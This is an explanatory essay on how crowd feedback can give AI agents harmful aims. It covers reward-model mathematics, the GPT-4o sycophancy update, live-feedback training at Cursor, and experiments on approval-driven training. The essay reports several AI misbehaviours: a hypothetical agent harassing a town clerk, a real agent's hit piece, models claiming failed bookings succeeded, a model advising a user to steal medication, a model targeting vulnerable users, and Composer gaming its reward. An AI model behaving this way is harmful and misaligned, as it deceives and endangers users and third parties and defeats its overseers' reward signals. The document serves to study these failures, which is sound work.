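# AI agents that take on harmful aims from the crowds that steer them

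## What it means for a crowd to steer an agent

Crowd steering occurs when the combined feedback of many people shapes an AI agent's aims, though none of them controls the agent. Suppose a hobbyist sets up an agent to post about planning decisions in a small town and tells it to write things that residents will want to read. The agent keeps notes on which posts earn the most upvotes, and finds that a summary of a council meeting earns four while a joke about the planning clerk earns ninety. So it writes more jokes about the clerk, then digs up the clerk's old holiday photographs, and by the third month it is publishing the clerk's home address and writing to the clerk's employer. The hobbyist never asked for any of this and stopped reading the posts weeks ago, and most of the residents who upvoted them thought they were enjoying a joke.

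### Agents, crowds and the route between them

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the longer the horizon of its goals, and the less anyone specifies how it should reach them. An image classifier has hardly any. A language model, which produces text by predicting how a text continues, gains a good deal of agency once someone connects it to a browser or an email account and to software that calls it repeatedly to pursue a goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) splits agency into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and an agent can have much of one and little of another. The planning agent, for example, is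 narrow but has enough autonomy to post for weeks without anyone reading its posts.

An aim is a stable tendency to favour certain outcomes across different situations, whether or not the agent can state it. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open whether an AI system wants anything as a person does.

Two parties have control over an agent. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can configure it or switch it off. Chan and colleagues call roughly this role the "deployer". In the example, the hobbyist is the operator. A crowd is many people who influence an agent but have no shared plan and no control over it. Each resident can press a button, but none can rewrite the agent's instructions.

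The crowd's reactions reach the agent through a feedback channel, such as ratings, replies, upvotes or payments. An aggregation rule then combines them into one signal. The forum in the example subtracts downvotes from upvotes. If the joke gets ninety upvotes and only the clerk downvotes it, it still scores eighty-nine, however badly it hurt the clerk.

The rule for combining votes can decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which the same ballots produce a different winner under each of three rules. Option C wins under the Borda count, which gives each option points for its rank on each ballot. Option A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes. Option B wins under ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head comparisons. So "what the crowd approves of"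 has no single meaning until someone chooses a rule, and a developer or platform usually makes that choice rather than the crowd.

### How human feedback trains a model

Feedback can change the model itself through training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes a standard recipe that starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. When Lambert prompted one such model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The developer first trains the base model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions.

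Next, people compare answers. Each of them sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From a large collection of these choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual version assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

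A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means about 73 per cent, and 2 means about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model receives only the score, not the reasons behind people's choices. Lambert calls this score "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what people value, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

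When that penalty is weak, training can turn a slight preference in the data into a near-certainty in the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the ideal end point of training, where an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr). Here r is the answer's score, and β grows as the penalty weakens. If there are two answers that start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5, the better-scoring one ends up with 62 per cent of the probability when β is 1 and more than 99 per cent when β is 10.

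A reward model also contains an aggregation rule, though perhaps nobody chose it. The standard method treats the people who compare answers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. Halpern and colleagues point out that when people really do disagree, fitting one score to all of them amounts to a collective decision. They set out a theorem showing that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the learned scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count would.

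*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequence with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. The Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so training would favour red even though three of the five prefer blue. Some developers reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different rule, which counts the head-to-head contests each answer wins. Under that rule, the same five people would train a model that favours blue.

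Many of the people who supply comparisons are hired annotators who follow a developer's instructions, so they are only loosely a crowd. Ordinary users fit the definition better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and that one update, soon withdrawn, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. (Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.) Each user who clicks is reacting to one answer, but training uses that click, along with many others, to change how the model answers everyone.

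### How an agent changes without retraining

Once training ends, a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, normally stay fixed, and the model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. Agents use files to carry information between sessions. For example, OpenClaw, which is software for running agents, has a *SOUL.md template*, a page of plain English that sets out an agent's character. According to the template, the agent's files are its memory, and it should read and update them. This file is "yours to evolve", but the agent should tell the user about any change. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a companion file with instructions for the agent to begin each session by reading its character file, a file about its user, and its notes from that day and the day before. In direct chats with its user, the agent also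 reads a long-term memory that it curates.

A crowd can influence this loop without anyone changing the model's weights. The planning agent posts a joke, later reads the vote count, and writes a note that jokes about the clerk do well. In the next session it reads the note and writes more of them. After enough such notes, it may add a line to its character file about holding officials to account without mercy. That line then affects every session, including those unrelated to the forum. Each edit may look reasonable by itself, but together they can produce drift, the gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from what its developer or operator specified.

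Researchers have built simulations with this structure to measure it. In *MicroVerse* (2026), every agent has a fixed initial profile and an editable current one, each listing values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The agent scores its own memories for importance from 1 to 10. When the scores of new memories add up to a set threshold, the model receives both profiles and a selection of important memories, and decides whether to revise the current profile. An observer can compare the two profiles at regular intervals. Votes also seem able to change how agents behave outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on a social network for AI agents posted more after a highly upvoted post and strayed further from their stated personas, although the voters were agents too.

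*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) identifies five layers where an agent can change: the original training on text, the later training on feedback, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights while it is in use. Changes to these layers differ in how easily a person can inspect and undo them. An operator can read a self-description, compare it with last week's version and restore the old one. Memory is harder because an operator can read its contents but can't see how they influence later decisions. Changes to weights are harder still, and show up mainly in what the agent does.

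### An inherited aim or an echo

An agent that writes cruel jokes for a forum that applauds them may just be repeating what worked a moment ago, in which case it should stop when the applause does. Three tests help to distinguish this from an aim adopted from the crowd: whether the behaviour persists after the crowd has gone, whether it appears in new situations, and whether the agent chooses means that serve the aim.

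To test for persistence, one would move the planning agent to a forum where nobody votes and see whether it still pursues the clerk. The agent would keep its memory, which is part of the agent. A small experiment by Tallam could serve as a template. A language model started with a self-description that called for cautious reasoning. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, put the model through repeated exchanges in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description but kept the stored memories. A second model rated how decisive the answers were on five risky workplace tasks. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the new description with memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift survived.

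The experiment covered only one family of models and five tasks. The new description also produced a score of 7.0 before any memories had built up, so Tallam's own edit caused the shift and the memories preserved it. A full test of crowd steering would have to start with the feedback and no edit.

The test of new situations puts the agent in a setting where the crowd never rewarded anything. For example, the planning agent could be asked to write to a shop's suppliers. If its letters are sarcastic, a habit of style has carried over, which is weak evidence of an aim. If it looks for somebody at the supplier to humiliate, the evidence is much stronger, because the agent is favouring the same kind of outcome in a different setting. Training on feedback is meant to carry something over. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model has to generalise from the answers, prompts and people in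 its data to those outside it. The test therefore has to establish whether what carried over is an aim.

Choice of means is probably the most telling of the three. Chan and colleagues count freedom over how to reach a goal as part of agency, and an agent's aim should be visible in how it uses that freedom. If the forum banned all mention of the clerk, an agent that was only echoing the crowd would gradually stop, or start joking about somebody else. An agent that aimed to harm the clerk would look for another way to do it, perhaps through a second account or a letter to the employer.

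The same test can show whether the agent has acquired the aim of hurting the clerk or the aim of winning approval, with the clerk's distress as a means. When offered a kinder kind of post that earns just as many upvotes, an agent that seeks approval has no reason to refuse, while one that seeks the clerk's distress will turn it down. The difference hardly matters to the clerk as long as the crowd stays the same, but it matters to anyone trying to repair the agent, because changing what earns approval would help if the agent seeks approval and do little if it seeks the clerk's distress.

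All three tests come in degrees, and an agent may pass one and fail another.

### Cases that look similar

An agent can also harass someone for other reasons, most plainly because its operator ordered it to. If the hobbyist had told the agent to drive the clerk out of the job, the aim would have come from one person who intended it, and the votes would have been incidental. In practice the two cases can be hard to tell apart, because an operator may write combative instructions without asking for any harm, and the agent's surroundings may then lead it to cause some. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a software maintainer who was the target of a real agent estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted alone, whether because of a combative set-up or its own edits to its character file, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent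 chance that a human was posing as an agent.

A coordinated attack involves many people who share a plan. Chan and colleagues include "individuals or coordinated groups who wish to cause harm" among the risks that agents bring. If fifty residents agreed in a private chat to upvote every cruel post until the agent learned cruelty, the vote count might look the same as before. But they would not be a crowd in the sense defined above, because they intended the result and worked together to get it.

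A harmful aim can also arise in training without a crowd. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on a model that became harmful because of further training on a narrow set of insecure code examples that researchers had chosen.

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the agent would have taken on the harmful aim without the crowd's feedback, with everything else unchanged. If it would have, the crowd did not steer it. Otherwise, the next question is whether the people giving the feedback had a plan. Whether the remaining cases count as misuse, misalignment or something else is a separate question.

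### The argument

The case for taking crowd steering seriously as a danger has four premises.

1. Feedback from many people can give an agent a lasting aim.
2. This can happen although no participant intends that aim.
3. Checks built to catch a bad user or a developer's error often miss it.
4. The agent can act on the aim at a scale that does severe harm.

The conclusion is that crowd steering deserves separate treatment as a threat, with tests and safeguards of its own.

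Premises 1, 2 and 4 are claims that something can happen, so one well-documented case would be strong evidence for any of them. Premise 3 is a claim that something often happens, so a single striking failure isn't enough to establish it. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a severe danger calls for checks designed for it if existing checks often miss it. Most people would probably accept that assumption.

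All four premises must also hold for the same kind of agent. A chatbot with a lasting aim of pleasing its users would satisfy premise 1, and a trading agent able to wreck a market might satisfy premise 4, but together these examples would not support the conclusion unless a crowd could also give the trading agent its aim.

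## How user ratings change a model in training

Training is the most direct way for a crowd to give an agent the lasting aim that the first premise requires. A change to the model's weights affects every conversation until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots, which have less freedom to act than the planning agent. But developers build agents on the same kind of model, and at least one company now trains a working agent on its users' reactions several times a day.

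### From a click to a score

Most replies never get a rating, so a developer needs a reward model that predicts what users would have clicked. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they built one for Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and roughly one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a record of whether it got a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they chose the replies so that a tenth had one. They then trained a reward model to estimate the chance of a heart from the conversation and the reply.

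Thumbs ratings can train a reward model in the same way, with a thumbs-up recorded as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. A convenient score is the natural logarithm of the odds of a thumbs-up. If half of the ratings on plain replies are thumbs-up, plain replies score ln(50/50) = 0. If 55 per cent of the ratings on flattering replies are thumbs-up, flattering replies score ln(55/45), or about 0.20. A slight preference for flattery is enough to produce this gap, and once the reward model has learned it, the model also applies it when scoring flattering replies that nobody has rated.

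The developer then combines this score with others. Han and colleagues used separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. They trained the model with the usual method, including the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. At each of about 10,000 steps, training favoured the best-scoring of four replies to a prompt.

### Why a slight preference grows

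In its idealised form, this kind of training looks for the new probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, and β sets how heavily it counts. A small β therefore means a weak penalty. (Some researchers use β for the inverse of this quantity, as in the expression e^(βr), so theirs grows as the penalty weakens.)

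At the best compromise, nothing is gained by moving a little probability from one answer to another. That is true only if reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, w = e^(reward/β), and rescales.

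The same formula shows what happens to a trait such as flattery. Let T be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, and take all averages over the starting model's answers. The trait's old share is average(T), and its new share is average(T × w) / average(w). Subtracting one from the other gives

change in share = [average(T × w) − average(T) × average(w)] / average(w)

The numerator is the covariance of the trait T and the weight w, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights. The denominator is always positive, so the trait grows exactly when this covariance is positive. When the penalty is strong, w is close to 1 + reward/β, and the change in the trait is roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β.

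Training can strengthen a trait that raters don't reward for its own sake, or even notice. If users like warm replies, and warm replies also tend to flatter, flattery will grow along with warmth. Something similar may have happened with emojis in Meta's character chatbots. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that they removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying emojis from earlier in the conversation. Another cause may have been that the kind of wording that scored well also tended to come with emojis.

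Suppose that 20 per cent of the starting model's replies are flattering, and that raters choose a flattering reply over a plain one 55 per cent of the time. The reward gap is again ln(55/45), about 0.20. The odds of a flattering reply start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.20/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
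| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The raters like flattery equally in every row, and only the strength of the penalty differs. The example assumes that all flattering replies have one score and all plain replies another, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that no other reward opposes it, and that training reaches its ideal end point. Real training usually stops short of that point, so the percentages aren't a forecast for any actual model.

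### When raters reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this mathematics to work out when training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user's message conveys. For a given prompt, training increases sycophancy exactly when the agreeing answers have a greater average weight than the correcting ones. If the penalty is strong enough, comparing the average rewards is sufficient.

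When the penalty is weak, a few excellent answers can reverse the result. Suppose that one in twenty of the plain replies in the example above were an excellent correction that scored 0.5, and the rest still scored 0. With β at 1, flattery would rise slightly, to 23 per cent. With β at 0.05, it would fall to about 1 per cent, because the excellent corrections would make up nearly all the replies. Raters who strongly reward a good correction could therefore keep a model from learning to flatter, even if they mildly prefer flattery most of the time.

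Shapira and colleagues also suggest that amplification almost disappears when a model starts out confident of the right answer and so rarely agrees with the false one. This seems too optimistic when the penalty is weak. In the worked example, flattery that started at 1 per cent would still reach 36 per cent with β at 0.05.

The reward gap comes only from raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. It depends on the average log-odds that raters choose agreement in these pairs, so agreement can win more often than it loses and still earn the lower reward. Suppose raters choose agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model will favour correction.

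To measure how common the gap is in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess to factual questions. One prompt was a question about whether muscle can turn into fat, followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

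These reward models scored truthful answers higher on most prompts, so a developer who looked only at the overall average might see no problem. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the measured gap may also reflect style, since answers written under an instruction to agree may just sound more encouraging.

A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts how behaviour changes. A language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. The researchers also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

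ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own questions, whereas hired annotators usually rate answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. They didn't test this. If they are right, users are a riskier source of feedback than hired annotators, and experiments on annotators' choices would understate how much sycophancy user feedback produces.

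Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, it would be 0.20, the same as the reward gap, and flattery would stay at 20 per cent. They prove that the resulting model is closer to the ordinary trained model than any other that meets the same condition, which suggests that it would keep most of what the model learned from the feedback. However, the penalty wouldn't remove sycophancy that the model had before this training. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes. They leave a practical test of the smallest penalty to later work, but cite earlier research in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

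### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in which user ratings may have made a deployed model worse is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

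As a hypothetical example, suppose that the primary reward scores flattering replies 0.25 lower than plain ones, while user ratings score them 0.20 higher. Flattering replies then score 0.05 lower overall, and with β at 0.1, training reduces flattery from 20 per cent to 13. If the developer halves the weight of the primary reward, flattering replies score 0.075 higher overall, and flattery instead rises from 20 per cent to 35, even though users like flattery no more than before.

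OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, after it passed internal review, and finished the next day. The Decoder (2025) reported many complaints on social media that the model had become too agreeable. On OpenAI's user forum, a user in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and said that the model sometimes called people divine. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the model "too sycophantic and annoying". The company later acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

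By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. In it, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

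OpenAI was more careful about the cause in its second account, published a few days later. It initially thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that several of them together may have caused the shift toward sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified it. OpenAI had also seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. MacStories mentioned another possible cause, a change to the system prompt. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift the ratings caused.

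Han and colleagues made such a comparison with Meta's chatbot. They trained three models that differed only in the weight on the reward for hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and assigned users to them at random. Each model answered at least a million prompts. The model with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the model with a weight of 0, and the model with a weight of 0.3 received 28 per cent more. The replies also became more positive and "bubbly". Training too hard for hearts led to repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

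Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both models trained on hearts, though helpfulness fell only slightly at the lower weight. Some of the decline may have occurred because more training effort on one goal leaves less for the others. But Han and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the data hardly helped. This experiment is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode that user reactions alone can change a model, although the changes it recorded were milder than those ChatGPT's users complained about.

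### Whether GPT-4o acquired an aim

An aim should outlast the crowd's feedback, appear in new situations and guide the choice of means. GPT-4o's tendency to flatter meets the first criterion fairly well. The updated model flattered people at the start of new conversations, before they had rated anything, and would presumably have continued if OpenAI had removed the rating buttons. OpenAI said that changing the system prompt reduced much of the harm, so instructions could partly suppress the tendency, but OpenAI had to switch to a different set of weights to remove it.

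The evidence that ratings change how a model behaves in new situations is weaker. The model praised people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger, which looks like one general tendency to please, but users may have rewarded each behaviour separately, since they rate ChatGPT conversations on all sorts of subjects. To find out, a researcher would need to know which kinds of conversation users had not rated, and look for the same tendency in them.

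Choice of means is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's accounts don't show that the model looked for another way to please a user when the first was unavailable. A chatbot that can only write the next reply has few means to choose from, and its flattery could come from a trained habit as easily as from an aim. Experiments on manipulation can test this more directly. The episode is therefore good evidence that training can give a model a lasting, harmful tendency that its developer didn't intend, but weaker evidence that the tendency was an aim or that ratings caused it.

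### Training on live feedback

People could have stopped OpenAI's update at either the training run or the release. Some developers now update their models from live reactions much more often. The clearest example is Cursor, a company whose code editor has a built-in agent called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

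In a comparison run on live users, Composer's edits after this training were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit, with cycles of one and a half to two hours. The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

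Other companies use live feedback more cautiously or less directly. Cognition, another coding company, uses feedback from real users to guide its training runs but does not describe updating its models continuously. At Meta, Nie and colleagues decided against using thumbs-up predictions as a direct reward. They had found that users of the character chatbots tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and they compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question. Nie and colleagues still use the predictions to help rank candidate replies for the training data, so users' clicks influence the model, but less strongly.

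Frequent updates of this kind are probably still unusual. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, contrast Cursor with most providers of language models, who train on fixed data and release a new model every few months. Human feedback is also only one way developers refine a model. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists it beside training on worked examples and on rewards that a program can verify. But the tools for live training are becoming easier to get. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a system that receives user feedback, updates a coding model and returns the new weights to the live service automatically.

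Cursor trains this way mainly because a simulated user is never quite like a real one. Developers can imitate a computer well enough to train a coding model, but imitating the person who gives the instructions is much harder. Behdin and colleagues argue more generally that the world changes after release, partly because of what the agent does, and that no training period can cover everything the agent will meet. If a useful reward signal is still available, an agent that ignores it will do worse than it could. Their examples include the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with passengers using a system that learns as it runs, and which earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue from it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes a similar view and has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience,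 as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports.

Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed model is safer because people can test it thoroughly. They say a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world changes around it, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that the operator can switch to. This answer is reasonable for a robot with a worn joint but less convincing for a chatbot, because their argument applies only where the reward signal is trustworthy, and it is disputed whether users' approval is. They also observe that a recommendation system can change its users' preferences, which makes the problem worse, because an agent that teaches its users to enjoy flattery will get better ratings for it.

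Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to earn reward without doing the job, but they think real users will quickly expose the problem. Cursor's experience with Composer partly supports this. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer was never penalised for them. Training then led it to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, because part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues caught both problems and changed the reward. These behaviours look more like choosing means to an end than anything reported about GPT-4o, though training may simply have reinforced each one separately.

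Programmers are well placed to notice such failures, because broken code soon causes trouble. But someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to cut off their brother may never find out that the answer was flattery, and may well give it a thumbs-up.

Frequent updates can also weaken the effect of the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. If each round penalises distance from the latest version rather than the original, the changes compound. In the worked example, one round with β at 1 raises flattery from 20 per cent to only 23 per cent. Ten such rounds multiply the odds of flattery by the same factor as a single round with β at 0.1, raising it to 65 per cent. At five hours a round, that would take about two days.

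## Experiments in which seeking approval led to deception

People who can't check an answer may reward a false one as readily as a true one. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagined a user who asks an assistant to reserve a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and clicks thumbs-up, and training on that click makes hacking more likely next time.

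Two experiments have tested whether training on approval can lead a model to deceive people. In both, researchers compared the same models before and after training, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-4o. Language models played the people, so the experiments are better evidence that such deception can happen than of how often it does.

### Lies about a failed booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built four settings. In the first, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and hopes to hear that giving in is fine. In the second, a user asks an assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. In the third, a user asks for advice on whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication.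 In the fourth, a user with firm political views asks a political question. A language model wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations.

The model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model from Meta that had already had safety training. A second copy played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did both. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely, using KTO, a method that needs only good and bad examples rather than comparisons. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

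Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking setting, the model learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem suggested selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the advice setting, the model left out the risks, and many more of the simulated users took the harmful step. In the political setting, it agreed even with extreme views. Harm also rose sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights.

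The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward these behaviours, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the details were also unrealistic. The booking software failed every time, and users who took the harmful step in the advice setting had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. It was harder to predict how easily this training would overcome the model's safety training, because the model behaved well in nearly all cases at the start and this kind of training can only reinforce replies that the model happens to try.

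### A vulnerable minority

Few people would approve of a therapist who recommended drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others gave high ratings to sound advice. A short profile at the start of each conversation described the user's character, for example as independent or easily led by the therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

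A small share of gameable users can be enough to reward harmful encouragement. Suppose that such encouragement raises the rating by 3 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 3 with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, encouragement raises the average rating only when more than half of them are gameable. If it can, it can encourage only the gameable users, which raises the average however few there are. The aggregation rule can also give a minority more weight. If 2 per cent of conversations all landed in the best-rated sixteenth, they would make up about a third of the thumbs-up examples.

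A model can learn to target gameable users from a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In one variation, gameable users' profiles mentioned red belongings and the other profiles mentioned blue ones. The model learned to target the users with red belongings faster than it had learned to target gameable users when the profiles described gullibility. In another variation, all conversations opened identically, so the model had to work out which users were gameable as it talked to them. It still learned to cause harm but often misjudged users, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

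### Attempts to prevent and detect the harm

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data helped little in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was under control.

Filtering worked better. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried filters based on a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also used the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from making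 them. The filter missed many of these subtler conversations, even though it had access to the booking error and its instructions listed hiding such an error as an example of deception.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxic language often showed little sign of the change, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2 per cent were gameable, the trained therapy model scored no differently from the original. One would expect this if the harm depends on a cue that the test questions don't contain.

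### When models compete for an audience

In the first experiment, the researchers chose users who would reward harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether harm would also emerge when an audience picked the message it liked better. The title is their term for competitive success that reduces a model's alignment. They later presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

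Models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later version of the model Williams and colleagues used.

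For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 using short biographies, some of them of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning it had written beforehand. The second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

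El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for five kinds of harm. Their best-known result is a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation, for Qwen trained with text feedback on social media. The trained model's posts beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time, which is 7.5 percentage points above an even split. The disinformation figure is a relative increase, as GPT-4o found disinformation in 4.79 per cent of the trained model's posts, up from 1.66 per cent for the original model.

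The summary figures for the other two settings combine gains and harms from different trained models. The sales summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain with a 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation, both from Llama but under different training methods. In the election summary, the gain comes from Llama and the harms from Qwen. The table below gives gains and harms from the same trained model, using text feedback.

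| Setting and model | Contests won against the original | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
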